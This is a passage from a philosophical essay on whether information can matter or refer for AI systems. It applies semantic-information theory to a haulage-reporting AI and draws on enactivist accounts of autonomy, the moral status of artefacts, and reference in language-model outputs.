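H(0.8) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

S = 1 − H(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits

Any report that agrees with her 80% of the time must contain at least 0.28 bits of information about her opinion.

The system therefore has 0.28 bits of semantic information, and it is about the manager's opinion. Some information about the road remains, but only because her opinion is connected with the road. The scrambled report is right about the road if it agrees with her and she is right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or if it disagrees with her and she is wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). So it is right 68% of the time and carries 1 − H(0.68) ≈ 0.10 bits about the road.

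Both figures rise as the manager becomes better informed:

| How often her opinion is right | Chance of renewal | Semantic information | Information about the road that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.28 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.71 bits | 0.55 bits |
| 100% | 0.90 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If she is never wrong, her opinion and the state of the road always match, so it makes no difference which of them the information is about.

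But suppose her opinion is right only 20% of the time. V is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26, while a scrambled report would still give 0.5, so the value of the information is −0.24. Since Kolchinsky and Wolpert equate negative value with misrepresentation, they would have to say that this system misrepresents the road, even though its report is always true. The mutant bacterium's own response can be blamed for the negative value in its case, but here only the manager is at fault.

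### The effect of an occasional check

Most operators probably check some reports and rely on their own opinions for the rest. Suppose the firm's calendar marks one day in four for checking. On those days the manager judges the report by what her drivers tell her, and on the others by her own opinion. The chance that she accepts a true report is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85, so V is 0.78. The system now has 1 − H(0.85) ≈ 0.39 bits of semantic information. This is information about whichever answer she will compare the report with, and roughly 0.18 bits of information about the road remain. Occasional checks therefore make the road matter more to the system.

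The result changes if the manager has no calendar and decides at random, after hearing the report, whether to check it. She still checks one report in four, and V is still 0.78. But nothing about the day now determines which standard she will use, so an analyst can no longer group the days by standard. No grouping that preserves less than 1 bit keeps V at exactly 0.78, so under the definition the system has 1 bit of semantic information about the road instead of 0.39 bits about the answer she wants. It is hard to believe that a report's meaning could depend so much on when the manager decides whether to check it.

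As with the simulated forager, the trouble comes partly from allowing no loss of viability, however small.

### Whether the report is about the road or the manager

Even where the calculation is stable, it seems strange to say that the report is about the manager's opinion. The system got its information about the road from a camera and has never received any from her. Its report matches her opinion only because both depend on the road. Two people who read the same newspaper will also agree about many things, but their beliefs are about the news, not about each other.

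A human case makes the objection clearer. Suppose a ship's lookout honestly reports whether land is ahead, and the captain keeps him on only if the report agrees with the captain's reading of the chart. With the same probabilities as before, the lookout has 0.28 bits of information that affects whether he keeps his post, and these bits are about the captain's opinion. Yet he is obviously telling the captain about land. One could reply that his eyesight has helped him survive in many other ways, whereas the haulage system has only its contract. But this doesn't explain why his report is about land on this occasion, when only the captain's opinion affects whether he stays.

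Teleosemantics gives a different answer in the haulage case. If training rewarded the system for matching the state of the road, its internal state has the function of indicating the road. Hiring the system out to a manager with strong opinions wouldn't change that function, because it depends on why training retained the state. This seems the more natural account of what the report is about, though it relies on the kind of history that Kolchinsky and Wolpert set aside.

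It is also not obvious why the amount of information required should decide what a state is about, as it does under their rule for choosing among the groupings. If we group the states of the environment by the road and ignore the manager's opinion, V is also 0.74, because the system's information about the road is enough to make it agree with her 80% of the time. Information about either the road or her opinion is therefore sufficient for renewal. Under the theory, the state is about her opinion because this takes 0.28 bits instead of 1.

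Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that there can be ties. Suppose an animal knows where two equally good meals are but has time to reach only one. Information about either meal would be enough, and the two amounts are equal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow the animal's state to have a different semantic content under each choice. If the two amounts in the haulage case had been equal, both answers would have been correct under the theory.

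There is a good reason for the rule, however. If we could remove part of the information without changing the system's viability, that part wasn't helping the system to continue. In the haulage case, some of the information about the road harms the system's chances, because an accurate report contradicts the manager on days when she is wrong. If we scramble the report only on those days, it will agree with her on half of them instead of none, and V will rise to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. A system that repeated her opinion would have a 0.9 chance of renewal, with 1 bit of information about her opinion and only 0.28 bits about the road.

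Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second measure, which counts only newly acquired information, also gives 0.28 bits about the manager's opinion, even though the camera points at the road. Suppose the system starts the day with no information about its environment and then observes the road once. To find the least information it needs to acquire, we again group the states of the environment, and grouping them by the manager's opinion again leaves V at 0.74.

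They also suggest identifying what a state is "best fit to represent" by finding the starting probabilities under which the system would gain most from its information. If the manager judges reports by the truth, the system gains most when its report always matches the road. If she judges them by her opinion, it gains most when its report always matches that opinion, whether or not they match the road. In the second case, a report of "open" is therefore best fit to represent that the manager thinks the road is open. This test doesn't rely on choosing the smallest sufficient amount, so the verdict isn't merely a product of that convention.

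The calculation therefore seems right that agreement with the manager is what matters to the system's continued existence. But that doesn't make the report about her, because the system, like the lookout, can report on something other than what keeps it in use.

### Drawing the boundary around the firm

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that an analyst should choose a boundary that suits the question, so we could draw one around the whole firm, including the AI system, the lorries and the manager, instead of treating the manager as part of the environment. We would then ask which information affects whether the firm survives. Suppose the firm has a 0.9 chance of surviving the year if it sends its lorries the right way that day, and a 0.1 chance if it sends them the wrong way.

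If the manager accepts whatever the AI system reports, the system on its own has no semantic information. But the firm routes its lorries according to the report. The firm's chance of survival is 0.9, and scrambling the report would reduce it to 0.5, so the firm has 1 bit of semantic information about the road. The report is much like the thermometer on the ward, whose reading means something to the people who use it.

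If she judges reports by her own opinion, the positions are reversed. The AI system has 0.28 bits, because agreeing with her keeps it under contract. But she rejects every report that contradicts her, so the lorries go where she would have sent them anyway, and the firm's chance of survival is 0.74 with or without the system. (The formal measure still gives the firm 1 bit, because it groups states of the road but not states of the firm, and so can't discard the unused report while keeping her useful opinion.) Information may therefore help an artificial system persist without helping the organisation that runs it.

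If she follows the report and later checks whether it was true, both the system and the firm have 1 bit about the road. This isn't a contradiction, since a cell and the animal it belongs to may both need the same information to survive. But we can't always use the theory to decide whether the report means something to the system itself or only to the firm. It may mean something to each, depending on where we draw the boundary.

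Kolchinsky and Wolpert hope to make the choice of boundary less subjective by looking for the boundary and length of time that give the largest amount or value of semantic information. An analyst could then find agents automatically, even in an unfamiliar physical system, instead of deciding in advance what to count as one. They leave open which measure would work best. Where the manager trusts every report, an analyst following this proposal would choose the firm over the AI system, because the firm has 1 bit and the AI system has none. Where she checks the truth afterwards, the two would tie on both measures.

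A more general difficulty is that the proposal would combine unrelated systems. Suppose two such firms on different continents each have 1 bit of semantic information about their own road. If we draw one boundary around both, the combined system has 2 bits about the two roads. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's usual viability function, which is based on entropy, the values of the information would also add up. An analyst looking for the largest total should therefore treat the two firms as a single system. The same reasoning would combine two bacteria on opposite sides of a pond.

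We could avoid this by maximising a ratio, such as the share of a system's information that is semantic. Combining two similar firms would not increase that share, but leaving out parts of a system might. A food-storing bird has a lot of information that it doesn't need, so a boundary that left out the parts of its brain holding this information could score better than one that included the whole bird. To avoid both results, we would have to require that the parts of a system belong together in some way, perhaps because they maintain one another. That requirement may well be right, but it doesn't follow from maximising semantic information.

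### When the environment observes the system

In the cases so far, the system observes something and its survival depends on what it finds. Kolchinsky and Wolpert briefly consider the reverse, in which the environment observes the system. Their example is a person with an artificial pancreas, which measures the glucose in her blood and delivers the insulin she needs. If she is the system, the device is part of her environment.

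If each person's device were connected to somebody else's glucose sensor, the devices would still receive realistic readings, but many people would get too much or too little insulin, and some might die. Information can therefore matter to a system that doesn't have it. The flow of information from a person to her device has great value for her survival, but the device has that information, and she may have no idea what her glucose level is.

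Many decisions about language models work this way. OpenAI counted the people who still chose GPT-4o, and Anthropic considered what users and researchers thought of Claude Opus 3. These facts affected what happened to the models, but the models didn't need to have this information. If somebody had swapped GPT-4o's usage figures with those of GPT-5.2, OpenAI might have retired the wrong model. Anthropic also interviews its models before retiring them, although it warns that the setting can bias their answers. It granted Opus 3's request for somewhere to publish its reflections, but it doesn't promise to act on every model's preferences.

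The haulage system depends on both the information it receives and the information it sends to the manager, provided that she judges its reports by the truth or by her own opinion. If we cover the camera, the report will be random, and if we leave the camera alone but garble the report on its way to her, the effect is the same. In both cases she will accept the report half the time, and V falls to 0.5. The bacterium needs only information from its environment, because it can swim to the food itself.

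People may keep a system because of its information about the world or because of facts about the system itself. A customer might keep a weather model because its forecasts are correct, or because it is cheap, fast or pleasant. Either reason gives the model a better chance of continuing, but only the first creates a persistence link that runs through its information about the weather.

We could also move the boundary in the case of the artificial pancreas, so that the system includes the device. Measuring glucose would then be part of how the system regulates itself, as it is in someone whose own pancreas works. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one could study such information as it passes between a system's parts. Including the device is a natural way to describe the person, and she is still recognisably the same person when we do.

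Including the manager in the haulage system seems harder to justify. Her checks would help the larger system regulate itself, but that system would be the firm. We would have explained what the information means to the firm without showing that it means anything to the AI system. The artificial pancreas and the manager both respond to information about something else and help to keep it going, so the difference must lie in what the arrangement is meant to preserve. If the artificial pancreas stops working, the person gets a new one, just as the manager gets a new AI system if the old one stops working.

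## Autonomy and dependence on others

A person with an artificial pancreas relies on a machine, but the rest of her body keeps her alive by digesting food, healing cuts and fighting infection. The haulage firm's AI system only reports on a road, while other people supply its electricity, repair its computers and decide on its contract. According to a family of theories in biology and philosophy, this difference is why information can mean something to her but not to the AI system. These theories call a system autonomous if its own activity produces and maintains the conditions it needs to exist. Engineers often use the word more loosely, for a machine that works without supervision.

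### Having to keep going

The philosopher Hans Jonas compared organisms with a torpedo that senses where its target is and corrects its course. The torpedo exists even when it is lying in a warehouse, but an organism must stay active to exist. Froese and Ziemke (2009) draw on Jonas to criticise robotics in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. They call the torpedo's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing".

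Jonas thought the source of all value was metabolism, the chemical activity by which an organism turns food into energy and into its own parts. A mouse can replace its atoms and remain the same mouse, but it dies if it can't get new ones. Jonas called this combination "needful freedom". He held that because the mouse can die and has to act to stay alive, it is concerned with its own existence, and other things are good or bad for it in relation to that concern. A robot with a flat battery is still the same robot, so it seems to have nothing to be concerned about.

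A candle flame also has to keep going, but few people would say it is concerned. The philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard calls the flame "self-maintenant" because it melts the wax that feeds it, stays hot enough to burn and draws in fresh air. It can't do anything different when the wax runs low, whereas a bacterium can switch from swimming to tumbling when conditions get worse. Bickhard calls a system that can switch between ways of maintaining itself "recursively self-maintenant", and he thinks representation begins with this ability.

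Swimming in a certain direction helps a bacterium only if the direction is a good one, so its swimming presupposes that the direction is good. If the bacterium follows a trail of saccharin, which can't feed it, the presupposition is false and the bacterium is in error. A frog's visual state indicates that flicking its tongue would lead to eating. If that indication is false, the frog can discover this for itself, because it ends up with nothing to eat.

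Bickhard's account implies that the bird whose stores a prankster moved is mistaken, because flying north presupposes that there is food in the north. This result doesn't depend on how the bird formed its memory. But the account also implies that the mutant bacterium that swims away from its food is mistaken in the same way, so it still doesn't distinguish a false memory from a perverse response to a true one.

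Alvaro Moreno and colleagues, including Matteo Mossio, try to describe more exactly how an organism maintains itself. They call something a constraint if it directs a process without changing much itself, as an artery directs blood. Arteries wear out over the years, and the body repairs them with materials that the blood brings. The heart pumps that blood and depends on arteries in turn. A system has organisational closure when its constraints depend on one another in this way. The water cycle lacks organisational closure because the mountains that direct the water don't depend on it for their upkeep.

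On this view, a part's function is what it contributes to the organisation that maintains it. The heart's function is to pump, as in teleosemantics, but because of how the body works now rather than a history of selection, so Swampman's heart would have this function from its first beat.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set out three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent even in a minimal sense. They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient:

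- Individuality: the system defines its own identity as an individual, and in doing so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself modulates its interaction with its environment, at certain times though not necessarily always.
- Normativity: the system regulates this interaction in relation to norms that come from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail by those norms.

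A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for individuals that distinguish themselves from their surroundings, as a cell does by producing its own membrane.

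Asymmetry was harder to define. An obvious suggestion is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird is doing something even though the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't help much either. Someone who falls off a cliff and someone who dives from it interact with the air and with gravity in almost the same way on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker idea, which they write as three equations:

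dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. In the first two equations, agent and environment each affect how the other changes. In the last one, the agent's state changes some of the conditions, p, during a limited time T. The diver uses her legs to go from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls her down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as another variable in it.

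Normativity excludes movements such as the tremors of Parkinson's disease. They come from the person's own body, but they don't answer to any norm of hers. It also excludes planets, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Interaction | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No |
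| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| A person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No |
| A kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bacterium swimming by its sense of chemicals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether something counts as the agent depends on the particular interaction. A kitten isn't the agent when its mother moves closer to warm it, but it may well be the agent when it suckles.

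They then describe a system that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down without the others. The network needs certain conditions in its environment, and it adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's search for boundaries lacked this requirement that the processes depend on each other. Under it, two bacteria on opposite sides of a pond would not count as one system, because neither one's processes depend on the other's.

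Barandiaran and colleagues allow the processes to be non-chemical. They suggest that patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices might also sustain one another, so an agent could be alive at one level and autonomous at others. On their definition, being alive is sufficient for agency in conditions that call for such regulation, but not necessary.

There is still a gap between what a network needs to continue and what is good for it. *Defining Agency* belongs to the enactive approach, which explains the mind by how living things actively make sense of their surroundings. *Living systems* objects that the dynamics between organisms and their environments don't justify attributing purposes to organisms, as enactivists do. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) considers whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only a term people apply to them.

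Froese and Ziemke claim that a meaningful perspective comes from an organism's precarious way of existing. They acknowledge that this doesn't follow by strict logic, and ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent a theory it makes possible. This is a fair way to defend a research programme, but a weaker basis for denying that anything could matter to a machine.

### The argument from stakes

People nevertheless use theories of this kind to argue that nothing means anything to the AI systems of today:

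1. Information means something to a system only if something is at stake for that system.
2. Something is at stake for a system only if its own activity maintains it.
3. Other people maintain present artificial systems.
4. So information means nothing to present artificial systems.

The claim about information and stakes is close to true by definition if "meaning" refers to mattering. If it refers to being about something, the claim has apparent exceptions, such as the belief that Napoleon was exiled to Elba. A defender can answer that people who hold this belief have a great deal at stake in other matters, and that only beings with such stakes can have states about anything.

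Froese and Ziemke take roughly this position. They argue that cognition is about something because an organism's encounters matter to it, not because designers or evolution have matched its content to the world. But this assumes that teleosemantics is false, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks training can give a state content. The argument is stronger as one about what matters to machines, and the rest of it can be tested on that reading.

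The claim that a system must maintain itself to have a stake could mean that it must do so without help, or only that it must contribute something to its own maintenance. The argument that present machines have no stake because others maintain them works only if being maintained by others rules out maintaining oneself, and living things usually do both.

### Infants, patients and symbionts

A newborn baby would die within days if nobody fed her, yet she clearly has something at stake, so having something at stake doesn't require self-sufficiency. She does contribute a good deal to her own survival, since her body turns milk into muscle and she cries when she is hungry.

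A baby's crying helps her only because an adult hears it and decides to do something. A language model's persistence depends in the same way on whether its operator likes its answers. This dependence can't be enough to show that the model has nothing at stake, since the baby has something at stake despite being dependent too. But going without milk harms the baby whether or not anyone minds, and it is much less obvious that anything harms the model independently of what people want from it.

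A patient paralysed by drugs after an operation may depend on a ventilator for all her breathing. Barandiaran and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a doctor operates on a patient. The surgery satisfies a norm that comes from the patient's own organisation, but the patient is not the agent. She has a stake in an activity she does nothing to bring about, so an argument from stakes should not require agency in every interaction that matters.

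As machines take over from a patient's heart and kidneys, her body does less to maintain itself, but her stake in what happens to her doesn't seem to shrink in proportion. We can imagine machines that also repaired every cell, so that her body did nothing to maintain itself but she could still think and feel. If having a stake required self-maintenance, she would then have no stake in anything, including whether she was in pain.

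Enactivists might reply that this could never happen, or that her thoughts and habits would still form a self-sustaining network. The second reply fits the broad definition of autonomy, but it implies that metabolism is not what counts, which makes it harder to exclude machines for lacking it.

Some organisms depend on others even more. The bacterium *Buchnera* lives inside the cells of aphids, which feed on sap, and makes amino acids that the sap lacks. The aphid supplies most of what the bacterium needs. *Buchnera* has lost so many genes that it can't live anywhere else or make some of the materials for its own membrane.

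On a closure theory, the bacterium and the aphid belong to one network, because each helps to maintain the other. The bacterium still has its own metabolism within that network, and Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to have several nested levels of autonomy. It isn't clear whether a shortage of nutrients should count as bad for the bacterium, the aphid or both, because their activities are so closely connected. Nobody infers that *Buchnera* has nothing at stake just from its reliance on an aphid for nearly everything.

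### Resources and standards

In all these cases, others provide the resources but don't decide what counts as success. Parents who believed that water was enough for a newborn would be wrong, and the baby would starve. If a doctor sets a ventilator too low, neither the doctor's opinion nor the hospital's rules can make that setting adequate, because what is adequate depends on what the patient's tissues need.

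The haulage system depends on its manager, who decides both whether to renew the contract and what counts as a good report. If she judges reports by her own opinion, a true report could still be called better, but only because it serves the firm's interests or the purpose for which people trained the system, not because it meets a need of the system's own.

A shepherd decides which way his sheepdog should drive the sheep, and he could reverse those commands, but he can't decide that the dog will do well without food. A system can therefore have some standards that come from others and some that don't. The fact that people set a machine's tasks doesn't settle whether it also has needs of its own.

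However, a system doesn't necessarily have something at stake just because its needs don't depend on other people's opinions. A laptop's processor slows down when it gets too hot, which prevents damage. Engineers designed this response, but physics limits how much heat they can make the processor withstand. The processor acts to stay within that limit, yet few people would say that overheating matters to it. Closure theorists can explain why, because the processor does not make or repair any of its parts. Their explanation requires both that the standard not come from others and that the system's own activity produce what is at risk.

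Chris Melhuish and colleagues in Bristol built robots that come closer to maintaining themselves. EcoBot-II ran on dead flies, which bacteria in its fuel cells broke down to release electricity. The robot used this electricity to move towards light and send out temperature readings. A later model could also take in food and expel waste. These robots weaken the claim that people maintain all present machines, since obtaining energy is a large part of maintenance.

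But the robots did not rebuild their motors or frames, and researchers had to provide the food. Even if a later version caught its own flies, it could run out of fuel, stand still for a month and start again after a meal. The bacteria inside it might starve in the meantime. If anything has a stake in the flies, the bacteria surely do, but that does not automatically give the robot a stake. Light and temperature interested the robot's designers but had little to do with its need for flies.

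A firm maintains itself more fully than such a robot. Its sales pay its wages, its staff produce what it sells, and it can replace every employee and building and remain the same firm, much as Jonas's mouse replaces its atoms. The biologist Francisco Varela developed the notion of organisational closure with living things in mind, but also applied it to social systems. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the enactive conception of agency, unlike one based on intentions, can establish that some systems with human members are autonomous agents.

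Yet when a firm goes bankrupt, we usually think of the harm to its employees, owners and customers. If bankruptcy harms only them and not the firm itself, then a system can maintain itself without having anything at stake. It could still be true that a stake requires self-maintenance, but it would require something else as well, as the candle flame also suggests.

On Moreno's account, the haulage firm's AI system has a function, whatever its designers intended, if its reports help the firm earn money and the firm uses some of that money to rent the system. A heart has a function in the same way, but when it fails, that is bad for the person. By the same reasoning, if the reports matter to anything apart from people, they matter to the firm rather than to the AI system.

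### What a machine would have to do

Froese and Ziemke wrote about robots, but their argument applies to artificial agents in general. They start with a thermostat, whose goal, a certain temperature, comes from people. Making the machinery more complicated doesn't change where the goal comes from. The researcher Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst. These inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke consider it a metaphor to say the robot wants a drink, because only an observer takes the input to mean thirst.

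They argue that nothing can be significant from a system's own point of view unless the system has constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. Constitutive autonomy, which is close to organisational closure, means that the system generates and sustains its own identity in conditions that tend to break it down. Adaptivity, a notion they take from Ezequiel Di Paolo, means that the system can tell when it is moving towards the limits of what it can survive, and can act to turn back.

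Self-production alone would give a system only one crude norm, by which everything that doesn't destroy it is equally good. Adaptivity allows for degrees, so a bacterium can be doing badly, and respond to that, well before it dies. Froese and Ziemke claim that self-production and adaptivity are both necessary for an agent to act intentionally, but not that they are sufficient.

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed a more permissive account. They count a system as cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that satisfy some "viability constraint", and they leave open where the constraint comes from. Their example is a robot that moves around a table without stopping or falling off. Froese and Ziemke reply that we could add a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table. The robot would then stop counting as cognitive as soon as it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no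 difference to it. This is a good objection to arbitrary rules, but it is less effective against the rule about falling off, because a fall might break the robot.

If Froese and Ziemke are right, engineers would have to create conditions in which an agent of this kind forms itself, rather than build one directly. Froese and Ziemke call this the hard problem of enactive AI. Letting robots evolve in a computer wouldn't solve it, because somebody has to specify the candidates before a program can select among them. Froese and Ziemke also report disagreement about whether a computer simulation of an autonomous system could itself be autonomous, so they don't rule out software in principle.

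The contrast between being and doing is less sharp than Jonas makes it. Some tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss, can dry out until their metabolism nearly stops, then revive when they get wet. Human embryos can survive for years in a freezer. Both can exist while inactive, much as a language model's weights do on a disk. A defender of Jonas can answer that the animal's own activity built the structure that survives drying, whereas people built the machine. That seems right, but then the distinction depends on how a thing came to be and can renew itself, not on whether it would vanish if its activity stopped.

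### Agents built on language models

A language model on its own only produces text. In recent years, developers have turned models into "agents" by connecting them to programs that carry out the model's instructions, return the results and prompt the model for the next step. Such an agent can search for a document, find that it is out of date and write to somebody for a newer one. It changes its own situation, so it has a better claim to interactional asymmetry than a model that answers one question. It still seems to fail the other two conditions, because its operator decides which files and accounts belong to it and its goal usually comes from an instruction.

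A harder case would be an agent that sells translations and uses the income to rent the computers it runs on. If business is poor, it lowers its prices or learns another language. Translating brings in money, money pays for computing, and computing makes translating possible, so each process would soon stop without the others. The agent needs customers to keep choosing its services, but many plants similarly need bees to visit their flowers, so depending on others' decisions does not by itself rule out autonomy. Whether the agent has run out of money also does not depend on anyone's opinion.

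Taken literally, the definition in *Defining Agency* seems to include this agent, at least while it is running. Many people would still doubt that bankruptcy mattered to it. They could require an agent to make its own material parts as well, but Barandiaran and colleagues deliberately avoided that requirement. Or they could say, as with the firm, that sustaining a network of processes isn't enough to make anything matter to the system.

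Recent work leaves both options open. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from the self-sustaining organisation of simple protocells to human autonomy. He holds that autonomous systems far from equilibrium create a distinct kind of causation that involves goals and norms as well as equilibria and laws. Bartlett and colleagues allow that digital life might be another kind of living system.

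Some accounts of agency don't mention self-maintenance. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which Barandiaran and colleagues quote, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This definition includes language-model agents, but also thermostats. It is useful to engineers but doesn't address whether anything matters to the system.

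Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also leaves out self-maintenance, but concludes that language models are not the kind of agent that can bear moral responsibility. Such an agent takes on commitments. Someone who makes a promise, for example, can later recognise that she has broken it and answer for it. Keshet argues that taking on commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and an ability to treat one's actions as one's own, and that language models have neither.

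Part of Keshet's case concerns how a model produces text. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and a program then picks one, often with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet denies that this is choosing, because an action belongs to an agent when the agent is its author, not when the action is unpredictable. He says the same of models that write out several chains of reasoning and settle on the most common conclusion, because he thinks they select it without endorsing it.

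Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice. But a model can also run without randomness, always taking the most probable word, and we would still have to ask whether anything in the calculation of the probabilities amounted to weighing reasons. On that question, Keshet relies on the claims that training captures only regularities in language and that a model's intentionality is derived. Both claims are disputed by philosophers who think training gives a model's states functions of their own.

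Keshet's conditions would also exclude newborn babies and bacteria, which can't take on commitments. That may be correct for moral responsibility, but it makes the account a poor guide to simpler kinds of agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms. A baby can have a great deal at stake without being responsible for anything, so a language model's lack of responsibility wouldn't show whether it had anything at stake.

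### Whether an artefact can have a good of its own

If something can go well or badly for a machine, people may have a reason to consider it for its own sake. In *The good of non-sentient entities*, Basl and Sandler approach this issue through synthetic organisms, such as bacteria that engineers design and construct. Because these are both organisms and artefacts, they are a problem for what Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, calls a central dogma of environmental ethics, the view that organisms, unlike artefacts, have goods of their own that deserve moral consideration.

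Basl and Sandler base a thing's good on selection. Whatever helps a maple achieve the ends its parts were selected for is good for it, and whatever hinders this is bad. Acid rain is bad for a maple even if nobody cares about the tree. The parts of a synthetic bacterium are also there because of what they do, although engineers selected them, so the bacterium has a good of its own on the same grounds.

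But people also choose a wheelbarrow's handles for their function. By the same reasoning, a wheelbarrow has a good of its own, and losing a handle is bad for it. Basl and Sandler accept this. They think the alternatives are worse, because they can find no reason to exclude artefacts that wouldn't also exclude synthetic organisms.

There is a strong reason not to make a thing's good depend on whether anyone had a purpose in making it. Suppose engineers made a bacterium for their own purposes, and it was identical to a natural one, molecule for molecule. Acid would destroy both in the same way, and it would be strange to say that it harmed only the natural one. The objection that a wheelbarrow's ends are really ours would also apply to the synthetic bacterium.

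It is a weaker reason for including the wheelbarrow. A closure theorist can say that both bacteria have a good of their own because they maintain themselves, and that the wheelbarrow has none because it doesn't. This view gives more plausible results in these cases, although some philosophers think it implies that flames and hurricanes have a good of their own too. On either view, a thing whose ends came from others could have a good of its own, though the closure theorist also requires it to have needs.

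Basl and Sandler's approach seems to imply that things can be good or bad for a language model too, because training retained its states because of what they did, though not because they helped keep the model in existence. Accurate prediction may then be good for the model, but it is not obvious that being retired would be bad for it. A theory based on self-maintenance would put the model's survival first, but only if the model maintained itself.

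Basl and Sandler treat having a good as making a thing a candidate for moral status. Whether that good gives anyone a reason to act is a further question. For example, someone could agree that rust is bad for a wheelbarrow and feel no obligation to protect it.

Many philosophers, including Peter Singer, think that a being must be sentient to have interests. Basl and Sandler respond that sunlight can be in a maple's interest even if the maple takes no interest in it. Those who base moral status on consciousness can accept this way of speaking and still say that only experience counts morally, because a maple that loses its leaves feels nothing.

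On their view, a being's suffering matters wherever its goals came from. People breed and train guide dogs for human purposes, but a guide dog's pain is as bad as a wolf's. A conscious machine could likewise take all its goals from its makers, do nothing to keep itself running and still suffer, and that suffering would matter. A robot that caught flies for fuel and rebuilt its own motors would have no moral claim on us if it felt nothing.

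Some people think that only living things can be conscious. They would agree about present machines with someone who accepts the argument from stakes, but they would still have to show that experience requires life. The fact that a machine depends on its operator for electricity, repairs and goals would not show this.

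## Words whose meaning comes from a community of speakers

People depend on others for the meanings of many of their words. The philosopher Hilary Putnam described speakers who cannot tell elms from beeches. Such a speaker may know only that both are large trees that lose their leaves in autumn, so nothing she believes connects "beech" with one kind rather than the other. Yet if she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches.

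Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Some people, such as foresters, can tell the trees apart, and everyone else uses the words for whatever the foresters use them for. Philosophers call this deference. If deference is enough for reference, borrowing the meanings of words doesn't by itself separate machines from people. A language model that has never seen an elm would be no worse off in this respect than Putnam's speaker. But philosophers disagree about what a speaker has to do to borrow a meaning.

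### Reference without knowledge

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, suggest that a speaker may need very little to refer to someone by name. They imagine Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved this, he says something false about Peano. If the name referred to whoever fitted Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the text would be true.

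Luke's word is connected with Peano through its history. Other people used the name for Peano, somebody wrote a sentence containing it, and Luke read the sentence. Putnam made a similar point about "water". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for. Externalism is the view that reference depends on such facts outside the speaker's mind.

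Suppose some ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail that looks like Luke's sentence. The trail doesn't refer to Peano, because the ants didn't get the name from anyone. A language model that learned from the sentence Luke read and then produced the same false claim would seem closer to Luke than to the ants. One might object that the model receives only strings of characters, whose shapes don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories that lead back to Peano. The model has no access to those histories, but neither does Luke, who wrongly thinks the name leads back to the person who proved incompleteness.

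This removes an obstacle to reference but does not show that models' words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers the way Luke does. They also distinguish whether its words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that a history is not enough. Their argument is short:

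1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models have no such attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

In support of the first premise, they imagine that a woman called Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to be talking about the equipment. What she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. Her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though another interpretation is more natural for her listeners.

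Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this argument from ambiguous words to all words, including "elm." Their example is the sentence "There is something in the boot." In British English a boot can be the luggage space of a car, but in Canadian English it is footwear. They hold that Sita's intention determines which kind of English she is speaking. Her intention can't do this alone, since she has no reason to expect listeners in Toronto to think of a car. But any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, so they conclude that every word needs an intention to connect it with a particular set of conventions.

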